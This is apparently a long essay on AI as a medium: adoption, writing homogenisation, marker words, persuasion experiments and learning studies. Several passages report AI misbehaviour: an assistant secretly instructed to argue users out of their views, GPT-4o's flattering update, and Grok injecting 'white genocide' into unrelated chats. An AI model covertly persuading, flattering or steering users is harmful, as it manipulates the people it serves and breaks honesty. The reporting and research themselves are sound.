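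People also use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI was adding features throughout, so habit can't explain all of the increase.

### Is it an environment?

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), the essayist L. M. Sacasas argues that anyone who recommends using AI wisely has misunderstood it. People can pick up a tool and put it down, but he sees AI as an environment that changes them from the inside while they believe they are the same. On this view, careful use does not protect them, and confidence in their own care probably makes things worse.

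Sacasas cites a reader at a company with 600,000 employees, who has noticed that the most careful teams there are getting worse at recognising when a safe option isn't a good one, and a computer scientist who told him he could feel his own judgement shifting. Sacasas admits that this evidence is anecdotal. Supervision could also explain the reader's observation, since the most careful teams may be the most closely supervised, and supervision makes people choose safe options even without AI.

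He takes a better argument from the writer Charley Johnson, who was responding to the author Steven Johnson's advice that people ask the model to argue against them. Charley Johnson says that an objection written by the model is still a fluent, ready-made view from outside the user's head, and that a tired user can give in to it as easily as to the first answer. An experiment could test this by comparing people who read the model's objections with people who have to write their own.

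The 2025 figures don't make generative AI look like an environment, if an environment is something people spend their lives in. The 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, which is about 26 each, or fewer than four a day, whereas the Americans in Winner's surveys watched television for seven hours a day. Heavy users send more than the average, though, and people also meet AI's output in emails and search results without ever opening an assistant.

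Sacasas's argument is stronger for this indirect contact. If colleagues, employers and schools all adjust to AI, one person's careful use won't shield her from the adjustment, just as careful driving doesn't reopen the shops in the town centre. But this is an imposed transformation, which can happen without changing how anyone thinks. Sacasas treats it as the same claim as AI changing people's minds, which needs evidence about individuals.

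Sacasas takes part of his view from Ivan Illich, who decided late in life that his earlier work was inadequate because the age of tools had given way to an age of systems, which people cannot stand outside of as they can with a tool. Following Illich, Sacasas recommends training one's perception through a kind of asceticism. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that vigilance fails, unless the asceticism consists largely of not using the technology.

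### The Pope and his critic

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, on 25 May 2026. He had signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the letter on industrial labour that became the foundation of modern Catholic social teaching. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises the 43,000-word letter as a warning that AI can be useful but is not neutral. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed a photograph of the Pope greeting Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, at the presentation.

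In the ninth paragraph, Leo rejects the idea that technology is neutral. A technology, he writes, "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". He therefore sees the choice as one between building another Babel and rebuilding Jerusalem, rather than between accepting and refusing technology.

The philosopher Antón Barba-Kay, whom Sacasas quotes, answers that this is what people mean when they call technology neutral, that it can serve good or ill and the choice is up to us. He says that calling AI a valuable tool that needs vigilance is like telling people to take cocaine "with a pinch of salt".

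Barba-Kay overlooks most of Leo's sentence. On the neutral-tool view only use matters, but Leo also names the people who design, pay for and regulate a technology. Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance* reads this as a demand that ethics shape the design from the start. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse reads the encyclical more radically. He compares it to the work of Shoshana Zuboff, who studies companies that profit from personal data, and thinks it criticizes a whole system that treats people as data, whatever particular companies intend.

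Barba-Kay is right, however, that a technology can do harm its makers didn't intend. The developers of the tomato harvester, for example, had no wish to ruin small growers. Leo's sentence traces every bad quality of a technology to a person who put it there, which implies that better people would make a harmless machine. Barba-Kay thinks AI would alter "the very conditions of our choosing and thinking" whoever made it, because its uses are as varied as those of language. The usage figures confirm that the uses are varied, but so are the uses of paper, and variety alone doesn't show that anyone thinks differently.

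Evidence from Canadian television in the 1950s partly supports both men. Voter turnout fell only where the public broadcaster ran the station, so it mattered who ran it, but newspaper circulation fell under both public and private ownership. A similar study of AI would compare an assistant funded by advertising with one run by a public body, and look for changes that appear among users of both.

### Print, prices and grain

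*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with print, markets and bureaucracies, and sets aside its effects on the individual mind. All four compress what many people know into something others can use. A baker who sees the price of flour go up doesn't need to know about the drought that caused it. A language model compresses text in a similar way. Someone who asks a chat assistant for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

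Generative models lose information when they compress their training data. Because developers train them to do well on average, they tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. Farrell and his colleagues therefore think AI may make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would. They think it could also make culture more varied, if people use models to find patterns across more fields than any one person could read.

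Who loses from the compression is a political question. Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi discuss it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), using an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Grain dealers there sorted wheat into grades so buyers no longer had to inspect each load. Suppose, using invented figures, that a grade allowed up to 3 per cent dirt. The owner of a grain elevator buys three equal loads, one with 1 per cent dirt and two with 4 per cent, and pays less for the two that miss the grade. He then mixes all three, which brings the dirt to 3 per cent, and sells everything at the higher price. Farmers felt robbed, but they had trouble organising against rules that looked merely technical.

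Farrell and Shalizi expect similar contests over AI, with no fixed winner. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate those figures. If the leaders turn to AI-written reports instead, the officials can manipulate the documents the model draws on. Innis looked for who monopolized each medium, but here both leaders and officials can use it.

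The comparison with older institutions also suggests remedies. Print eventually got editors, peer review and libel law, and banks got deposit insurance. People fought for these safeguards over long periods, and Farrell and his colleagues expect similarly long fights over AI.

The 2025 article's claim that large language models are no more like intelligent agents than library catalogues are is now hard to defend, because people give the models long tasks that a catalogue cannot do. The Next Web reports that the number of active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, while requests for tasks that OpenAI estimated at eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold. Most of the article's argument still holds, because markets and bureaucracies also produce results that nobody in them chose.

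### A normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also look to history, but to judge how quickly technologies change society. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes them as treating AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They distinguish between what a model can do, the products built on it, the time users take to learn those products, and the still longer time organisations and laws take to adapt. The benefits and harms reach society only at the later stages, which gives people many chances to intervene.

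Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", but they don't mean that it is dull or harmless. Cars and social media were normal technologies too, and both had effects that nobody predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots similarly surprised most observers. They also reject technological determinism.

Radiology is often cited as an example of slow change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to an essay in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since deployed more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016.

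Other evidence of slow adoption has not held up. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users and then about a year to reach 200 million, which suggested that growth was slowing. It has since passed a billion. They could reply that having an account isn't the same as changing how one works, and the example of hospitals supports them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction barely held in 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues,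 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that this doesn't test their prediction, because giving to charity isn't against anyone's interests.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the historical comparison breaks down if AI starts to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles are outside the technology, in institutions and regulation, but concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself.

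They also describe a transformation imposed on users, though they don't call it that. People who got the internet in the 1990s first heard about it, then tried it at work, then waited for prices to fall. A new AI feature reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, so each of them has to decide whether to use it, and others may ask those who decline why.

### A medium that acts

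Some writers think all these comparisons understate AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself, unlike a printing press, which couldn't write a book, or a bomb, which can't choose its target. If he is right, McLuhan's questions about roads and lamps leave out the most important thing about AI.

| | Printed book | Television | Chat assistant |
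|---|---|---|---|
| Who composes the content | An author | A broadcaster's staff | The model, in response to the user |
| What two people receive | The same text | The same programme | Different replies |
| Response to a question | None | None | A reply, usually within seconds |
| How the makers change it | A new edition | A later programme | An update that reaches everyone at once |
| Effects without a reader or viewer | None | None | It can send emails or edit files, if a user allows it |

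A reader who questions a text written by generative AI gets a new answer, which removes one of Socrates' complaints about writing. Generative AI also blurs McLuhan's line between a medium and its content. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the content, because it changed what the model wrote. But the change went in the same direction whether people asked about recipes or divorce, which is how McLuhan expected a medium to work.

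The last row covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes companies at the forefront moving from getting help to delegating whole tasks. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* found that people were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something. As people delegate more, they see less of how the result was produced, much as a printed spreadsheet doesn't show its formulas.

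People have long delegated work to machines. The door closer that Latour described does a porter's job, but it shuts the door the same way every time, and its maker could predict the movement. Someone who tells an AI agent to cut the travel budget doesn't know whether it will cancel a flight or write to the hotel, and neither do its developers. McLuhan's approach can still help explain how delegation affects the person who delegates, but it has little to offer on how the agent's actions affect other people, such as the hotel manager who gets the email.

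Farrell and Shalizi distrust the word "agent" because it makes people picture a rival mind and forget the system's owners. The warning is fair, but an email sent by an agent can both profit the agent's owner and result from steps that nobody planned.

### The script in writing

Akrich had to work out a product's script by watching people use it, but AI companies now publish much of their products' scripts. OpenAI issued the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. These documents mainly prescribe what the model should do, but they also contain a view of the user. Anthropic, for instance, writes that it wants people to come back to Claude because it does them good, not out of compulsion.

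They also settle questions of authority, in Winner's sense. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks its own rules above those of a business that builds on its model, and the business's instructions above the user's. A passenger who asks an airline's assistant about a cheaper rival will get as much help as the airline permits, within OpenAI's limits. Microsoft published a draft code in September 2026 that ranks human control above a model's capability and finishing the task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

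Governments can have scripts too. Farrell and Shalizi note that Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that methods like Anthropic's could make such training more thorough.

Unlike the weight on a hotel key, which guests feel whether or not the manager has explained it, a written rule for a model works only if training instils it, and training is imprecise. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o two months after adding a rule against flattery to its Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one principle against another and sent them to twelve models. The replies diverged sharply in over 70,000 cases. When OpenAI's models disagreed among themselves, they were far more likely to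 break the Model Spec. The specifications were part of the problem, because AI judges applying the same text often disagreed about whether a reply complied.

Even a model that behaves as its makers intended in every conversation can have effects they did not intend across many conversations. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models, employers would pay more for a worker whose letter was closely tailored to the job, since writing one took effort. Afterwards they would not. An assistant may help each applicant write a good, honest letter, but once most applicants have the same help, a careful letter no longer helps anyone get the job, including the people who still write their own.

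## AI's effect on how people write and what they believe

The careful cover letters on Freelancer.com lost their value once any applicant could generate one with AI. Researchers also worry that texts people write with AI are becoming more alike. A handful of models write replies for hundreds of millions of people, and training pushes each model towards likely phrasing. Any similarity is harder to spot than in printed copies of a page, because the replies differ from user to user.

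If 30 per cent of the seaside adventures in a model's training text involved buried treasure, and no other plot was as common, a model that always chose the most likely plot would suggest buried treasure every time. Real assistants choose with some randomness, so their suggestions vary more, but training on people's approval can narrow the range again by favouring the kind of answer most raters like. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which reviews the research, adds that writing converges even when people use models from different companies.

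### Better stories, fewer plots

In a hypothetical example, ten people each write a seaside story with a different plot, and readers give every story 5 out of 10. Then all ten get an AI assistant that suggests a buried treasure plot. Six use that plot, which is better than their own, and score 7. The other four ignore it and still score 5.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
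| Average score | 5 | 6.2 |
| Different plots | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that two stories picked at random share a plot | 0 | 1 in 3 |

Nobody's story got worse, and the six had a good reason to accept. But anyone who reads several of the stories, such as an editor filling an anthology, loses out.

In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one plot idea or for up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more like one another. Access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.56 standard deviations.

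Researchers usually measure how similar texts are with embeddings, long lists of numbers that a program computes from each text. Texts with related meanings should get similar lists. Fengming Liu had used this method on Reddit and found that conservatives' comments, far more than liberals', had begun to converge after ChatGPT's release. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) then showed that this result was mostly an error, because the program used gives longer texts more similar lists whatever they are about. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so their measured similarity stopped falling too, which looked like convergence. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81 per cent of the measured difference between the two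 groups remained.

After correcting for length, they found no convergence that began with ChatGPT in either group, nor on the technical sites of Stack Exchange, where people answer one another's questions. Doshi and Hauser's result held up under the same checks with three different embedding programs, although one common statistical correction reversed it, which Liu and Shu attribute to the correction itself. Convergence is therefore well supported where researchers offered writers the same source of ideas, but unproven for public discussion as a whole. Forum users may take few or no ideas from AI.

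### "Delve" and the other marker words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted words in 15.1 million abstracts and looked for those that appeared more often in 2024 than earlier trends predicted. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Nearly all the excess words in 2024 were matters of style, whereas those during the pandemic had nearly all concerned subject matter, such as "remdesivir". They estimated from this excess that at least 13.5 per cent of 2024 abstracts had been processed with language models.

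Their follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), gets a higher figure, partly by using a tighter calculation. In December 2025, half of all abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33 per cent. The extra 17 points must come from the 67 per cent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so AI must have been used in at least 17 of every 67 of those, or about a quarter, and presumably in the same share of the rest. With a longer list of words and whole papers instead of abstracts, the estimate for that month is 89 per cent. That estimate includes papers in which AI edited only one part, and it relies on projecting human writing habits three years ahead.

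Biomedical papers from different countries also became more alike. Before ChatGPT, authors in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words much less than authors in English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the two groups used them about equally. Many authors in the first group presumably wanted their papers to read more like the others, since editors and reviewers can judge a good experiment more harshly when the English is awkward.

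In an experiment with Indian and American writers, AI suggestions led the Indians to write in a more Western style, a less welcome kind of convergence. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people to write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival, with and without an AI that offered to finish their sentences. The AI tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. When an Indian participant typed "S" for the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan, it might suggest Shaquille O'Neal. The Americans gained more speed from the suggestions, while the Indians kept more of them but also had to correct them more often.

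None of this shows that the writers' own vocabulary changed, because the model may have written the words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for the same words in speech. In an expanded version of the study, they analysed transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes, after screening out scripted ones with a program trained on human judgements of how spontaneous a recording sounded. They compared each word ChatGPT favours with a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

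They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms throughout, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment was one short session, so it can't show how long the habit lasts, but random assignment rules out an existing preference for the chatbot's words as the explanation.

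The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell below the level Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT. By then journalists had made the word famous as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Use of "boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, remained elevated. Anyone who has stopped saying "delve" for fear of sounding like a chatbot has changed their speech because of AI, even if they have never used a chatbot.

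### Do similar words mean similar thoughts?

People can adopt new words without changing their goals, so the studies of vocabulary don't show that AI is changing people's sense of themselves. A scientist whose abstract contains "crucial", for example, may have run exactly the experiment she planned. *AI Is Already Shaping Who We Are*, a 2026 essay in TIME, nevertheless treats words like "delve" as evidence of such a change.

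Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from thought, because two programs can do the same thing in different words. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), Gordon Burtch studied entries to programming contests on Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. Programmers often have to pick a number, called a seed, to start a sequence of random numbers, and almost any number will do. Contestants increasingly picked 42, an old programmers' joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that language models seem to have reinforced. Their code became more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no sign that they were solving the problems in more similar ways. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, describes a similar result by Sourati and others, who found in 880,000 texts that models made the style more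 uniform without changing the core content.

Writers' ideas become more alike when a model supplies them. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers took plots from GPT-4, and their stories had similar plots. Moon, Green and Kushlev compared college admissions essays by people with essays by GPT-4. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), the human essays added two to eight times as much to the variety of the whole collection. Because GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, the comparison shows the most variety that writers could lose by handing over the task.

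How much AI narrows people's ideas may therefore depend on what they ask it to do. Most requests for writing help on ChatGPT in 2025 were to change text the user had already written. Such edits would tend to spread a style more than a set of ideas, though they can also alter an argument.

### Can prompts bring back the variety?

A defender of AI could argue that lazy use causes the sameness. In the example of the ten seaside writers, if the assistant had offered each of the six a different but equally good plot, the average score would still be 6.2 and there would again be ten plots. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested a similar idea by extending Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The researchers had GPT-style models play ten different characters and produce 300 plots, checked that the plots varied, and gave them to human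 writers. They concluded that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same set-up, and that designers can avoid it.

Working with AI over a longer period can even increase variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), groups of humans, models, or both rewrote stories over many rounds. The model-only groups began with the most varied stories but became steadily less varied. The mixed groups began with about as much variety as the human groups and ended with the most. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier experiments each tried only a few fixed combinations of model, task and users, so their results may not hold for other designs.

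Other attempts have worked less well. Moon and his colleagues also changed GPT-4's prompts and settings, such as how much randomness it uses. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), human essays still contributed more new ideas. Switching to another company's model may not help much either if the companies' models push writing the same way.

The successful designs also relied on researchers to create the variety. The researchers wrote the ten characters, and the writers only had to read the plots. An ordinary user who wants an unusual idea has to know that the first suggestion is common, which she can't tell from a single story. Few people changed the model in ChatGPT's menu even to get better answers for themselves, so it seems unlikely that many will change their prompts to give other people more varied reading. Companies could build variety into the default, as the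 researchers did, with little downside for any one user.

### An assistant with an opinion

A model that favours some ideas over others could also affect what people believe. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known test of this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side. Their answers to a survey afterwards did too.

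Several of the same researchers followed this with a larger study of 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reports that people's views again moved towards the assistant's, this time on issues such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Most participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after made no difference. Views shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

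*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for how an AI assistant's suggestions can change a writer's mind even when she rejects them. The study's participants accepted only ideas they already agreed with, but a biased assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. For example, a writer might be able to think of three reasons for standardised tests and three against. If the assistant keeps prompting her with reasons against, she will spend most of her time on those, and may end up with a post and an opinion that lean that way, although she agreed with every sentence in the post. The research wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, so this remains a hypothesis.

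People may also resist a machine less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but Tomaino and his colleagues told some participants they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had said there is little point in trying to change an AI's position because it is fixed in advance.

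### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users choose it. They built a chat assistant with web search and a phone app, and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

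| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point difference in support is small enough that the true effect could be zero. The broader measure in the first row, which combines three questions, showed a barely statistically significant shift.

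One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it touches on jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the covert argument. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it.

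Even the people who received the covert argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity doesn't explain everything. Length also seems to matter a great deal. The sentences naming basic income in a covert conversation typically totaled 54 words, while the open chatbot wrote 212. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran contests between AI and expert persuaders and found that the AI won mainly by supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

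A side experiment in the same study helps to reconcile its main result with Jakesch's. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. This group's views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations relative to those of people who got a balanced account, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A hidden bias can therefore change views fairly effectively when people discuss the subject at length. Companies have less control over whether people have such discussions than over the bias. In one week of September 2026, only about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

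A company that pushed harder would risk discovery. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and users noticed at once. Even with the restrained version, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it. The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do, since the researchers only changed the assistant's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. They also note that a small shift could decide a close election.

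Karthik Tadepalli asks in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) why there is no evidence of large-scale persuasion, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. One reason may be that few people sit through the argument, as the basic income experiment suggests. But a one-point shift would also be very hard to detect in an ordinary election, so the lack of evidence can't rule out effects of that size.

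### Influence that people don't notice

McLuhan and his successors thought a medium affected people slowly and without their noticing. The basic income experiment is evidence against one version of this idea, that small exposures to an opinion add up. In weekly surveys, the covert group's views never moved detectably away from the others', and the gap didn't grow. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for covert arguments later received more than twice as many as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

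McLuhan dismissed Schramm's research on children and television for measuring content. He would probably have dismissed this experiment too, since arguments about basic income are content, and here he would have a point. All 3,160 people used the same assistant for twelve weeks, so comparing the groups can't reveal effects shared by everyone, such as greater trust in fluent answers. To detect those effects, the researchers would need a group without any assistant, like Town B before it got television.

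The picture-guessing game is better evidence for unnoticed influence, because 97 per cent of the players missed the pattern and most copied it anyway. The chatbot used its chosen words in every round, whereas the covert argument came up once or twice in eight weeks. If frequency matters, users are most likely to pick up habits that appear in nearly every reply, such as a confident tone or a readiness to agree. ChatGPT's users noticed "delve" within about eighteen months, while still using the chatbot, and many seem to have stopped saying it. This fits poorly with McLuhan's further claim that people fully notice an environment only after another has replaced it.

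## AI's effect on skill, judgement and attachment

A writer who notices that she has picked up "delve" from a chatbot can stop using it. Losing the ability to write without help would be more serious, but people who worry about this often confuse three things: handing over a task, losing a skill and never learning it. A taxi driver who knows her city and turns on the satnav to see the traffic has only handed over a task. If she can't cross town without it five years later, she has lost a skill. Her son, who has used satnav since his first driving lesson, never learned the streets.

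To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test the same people without AI before and after they have used it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, uses "deskilling" to mean the decline of skills that clinicians already had. To find out whether AI keeps beginners from learning, researchers have to compare beginners who had AI with beginners who didn't, and test both groups without it. Most experiments on AI so far have tested learners, because a skill can take years to fade.

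### Maths practice in Turkey

The best-known experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports how nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned each classroom to one of three conditions for the practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook, others had a plain chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a tutoring version that gave hints without revealing the answer. For the tutoring version, teachers had written out the solution to every problem and the mistakes pupils usually make.

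| Score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain assistant | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils who used the plain assistant scored 48 per cent higher than the control group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores.

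The researchers think the plain assistant harmed pupils mainly because they copied its answers, not because it misled them. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the assistant was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers typed in the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each problem. But its errors lowered practice scores far more than exam scores. If the researchers are right, a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem, because a pupil who copies a correct answer gets no more practice than one who copies a wrong answer.

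The study covers one school, and each exam came right after the practice, so it measures what pupils learned in an hour or so. The estimated drop of 5.4 points is also uncertain, and the true drop could plausibly be anything from one point to nearly ten.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop among adults in a set of online experiments. In the second experiment, 585 Americans worked on fractions such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solution. After eleven problems the researchers removed it without warning and set three more. People who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of these, against 77 per cent in the control group. Participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, so few had much reason to learn fractions. The first experiment found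 a wider gap, 57 per cent against 74, but weak participants in its AI group could pass the entry requirement by copying from the assistant, so it screened out fewer of them.

### Trials in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay. Half the students could use AI. In a test straight afterwards, without AI, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

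Part of the explanation is what the students had to learn. The Middlebury students needed to find and understand new facts, which an assistant can explain, while the Turkish pupils were practising a method they could only learn by using it. The Middlebury students also had a fixed amount of time, so those who saved effort on writing spent more time reading. A student at home can stop working early instead. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily answer, and they did worse on later questions under supervision. The study had no random assignment, and much else in students' lives changed over those ten years.

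AI tutors built for teaching have also done well. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) reports that one such tutor improved performance in a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi tested another with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Its pupils solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils who had worked with human tutors alone. But a human tutor read every message from the AI and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. The trial therefore compared human tutors with and without AI, and provides little evidence about pupils using a chatbot alone.

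### Programmers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 working programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Alex Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

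The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for.

| What they asked the assistant to do | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Explain ideas only | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 68% | 24 |
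| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people in the lower half of the table averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The groups are very small, though, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to them, so a programmer who kept pasting in errors may already have been confused. They also told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, which gave people little reason to stop and learn.

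### Doctors after the software is switched off

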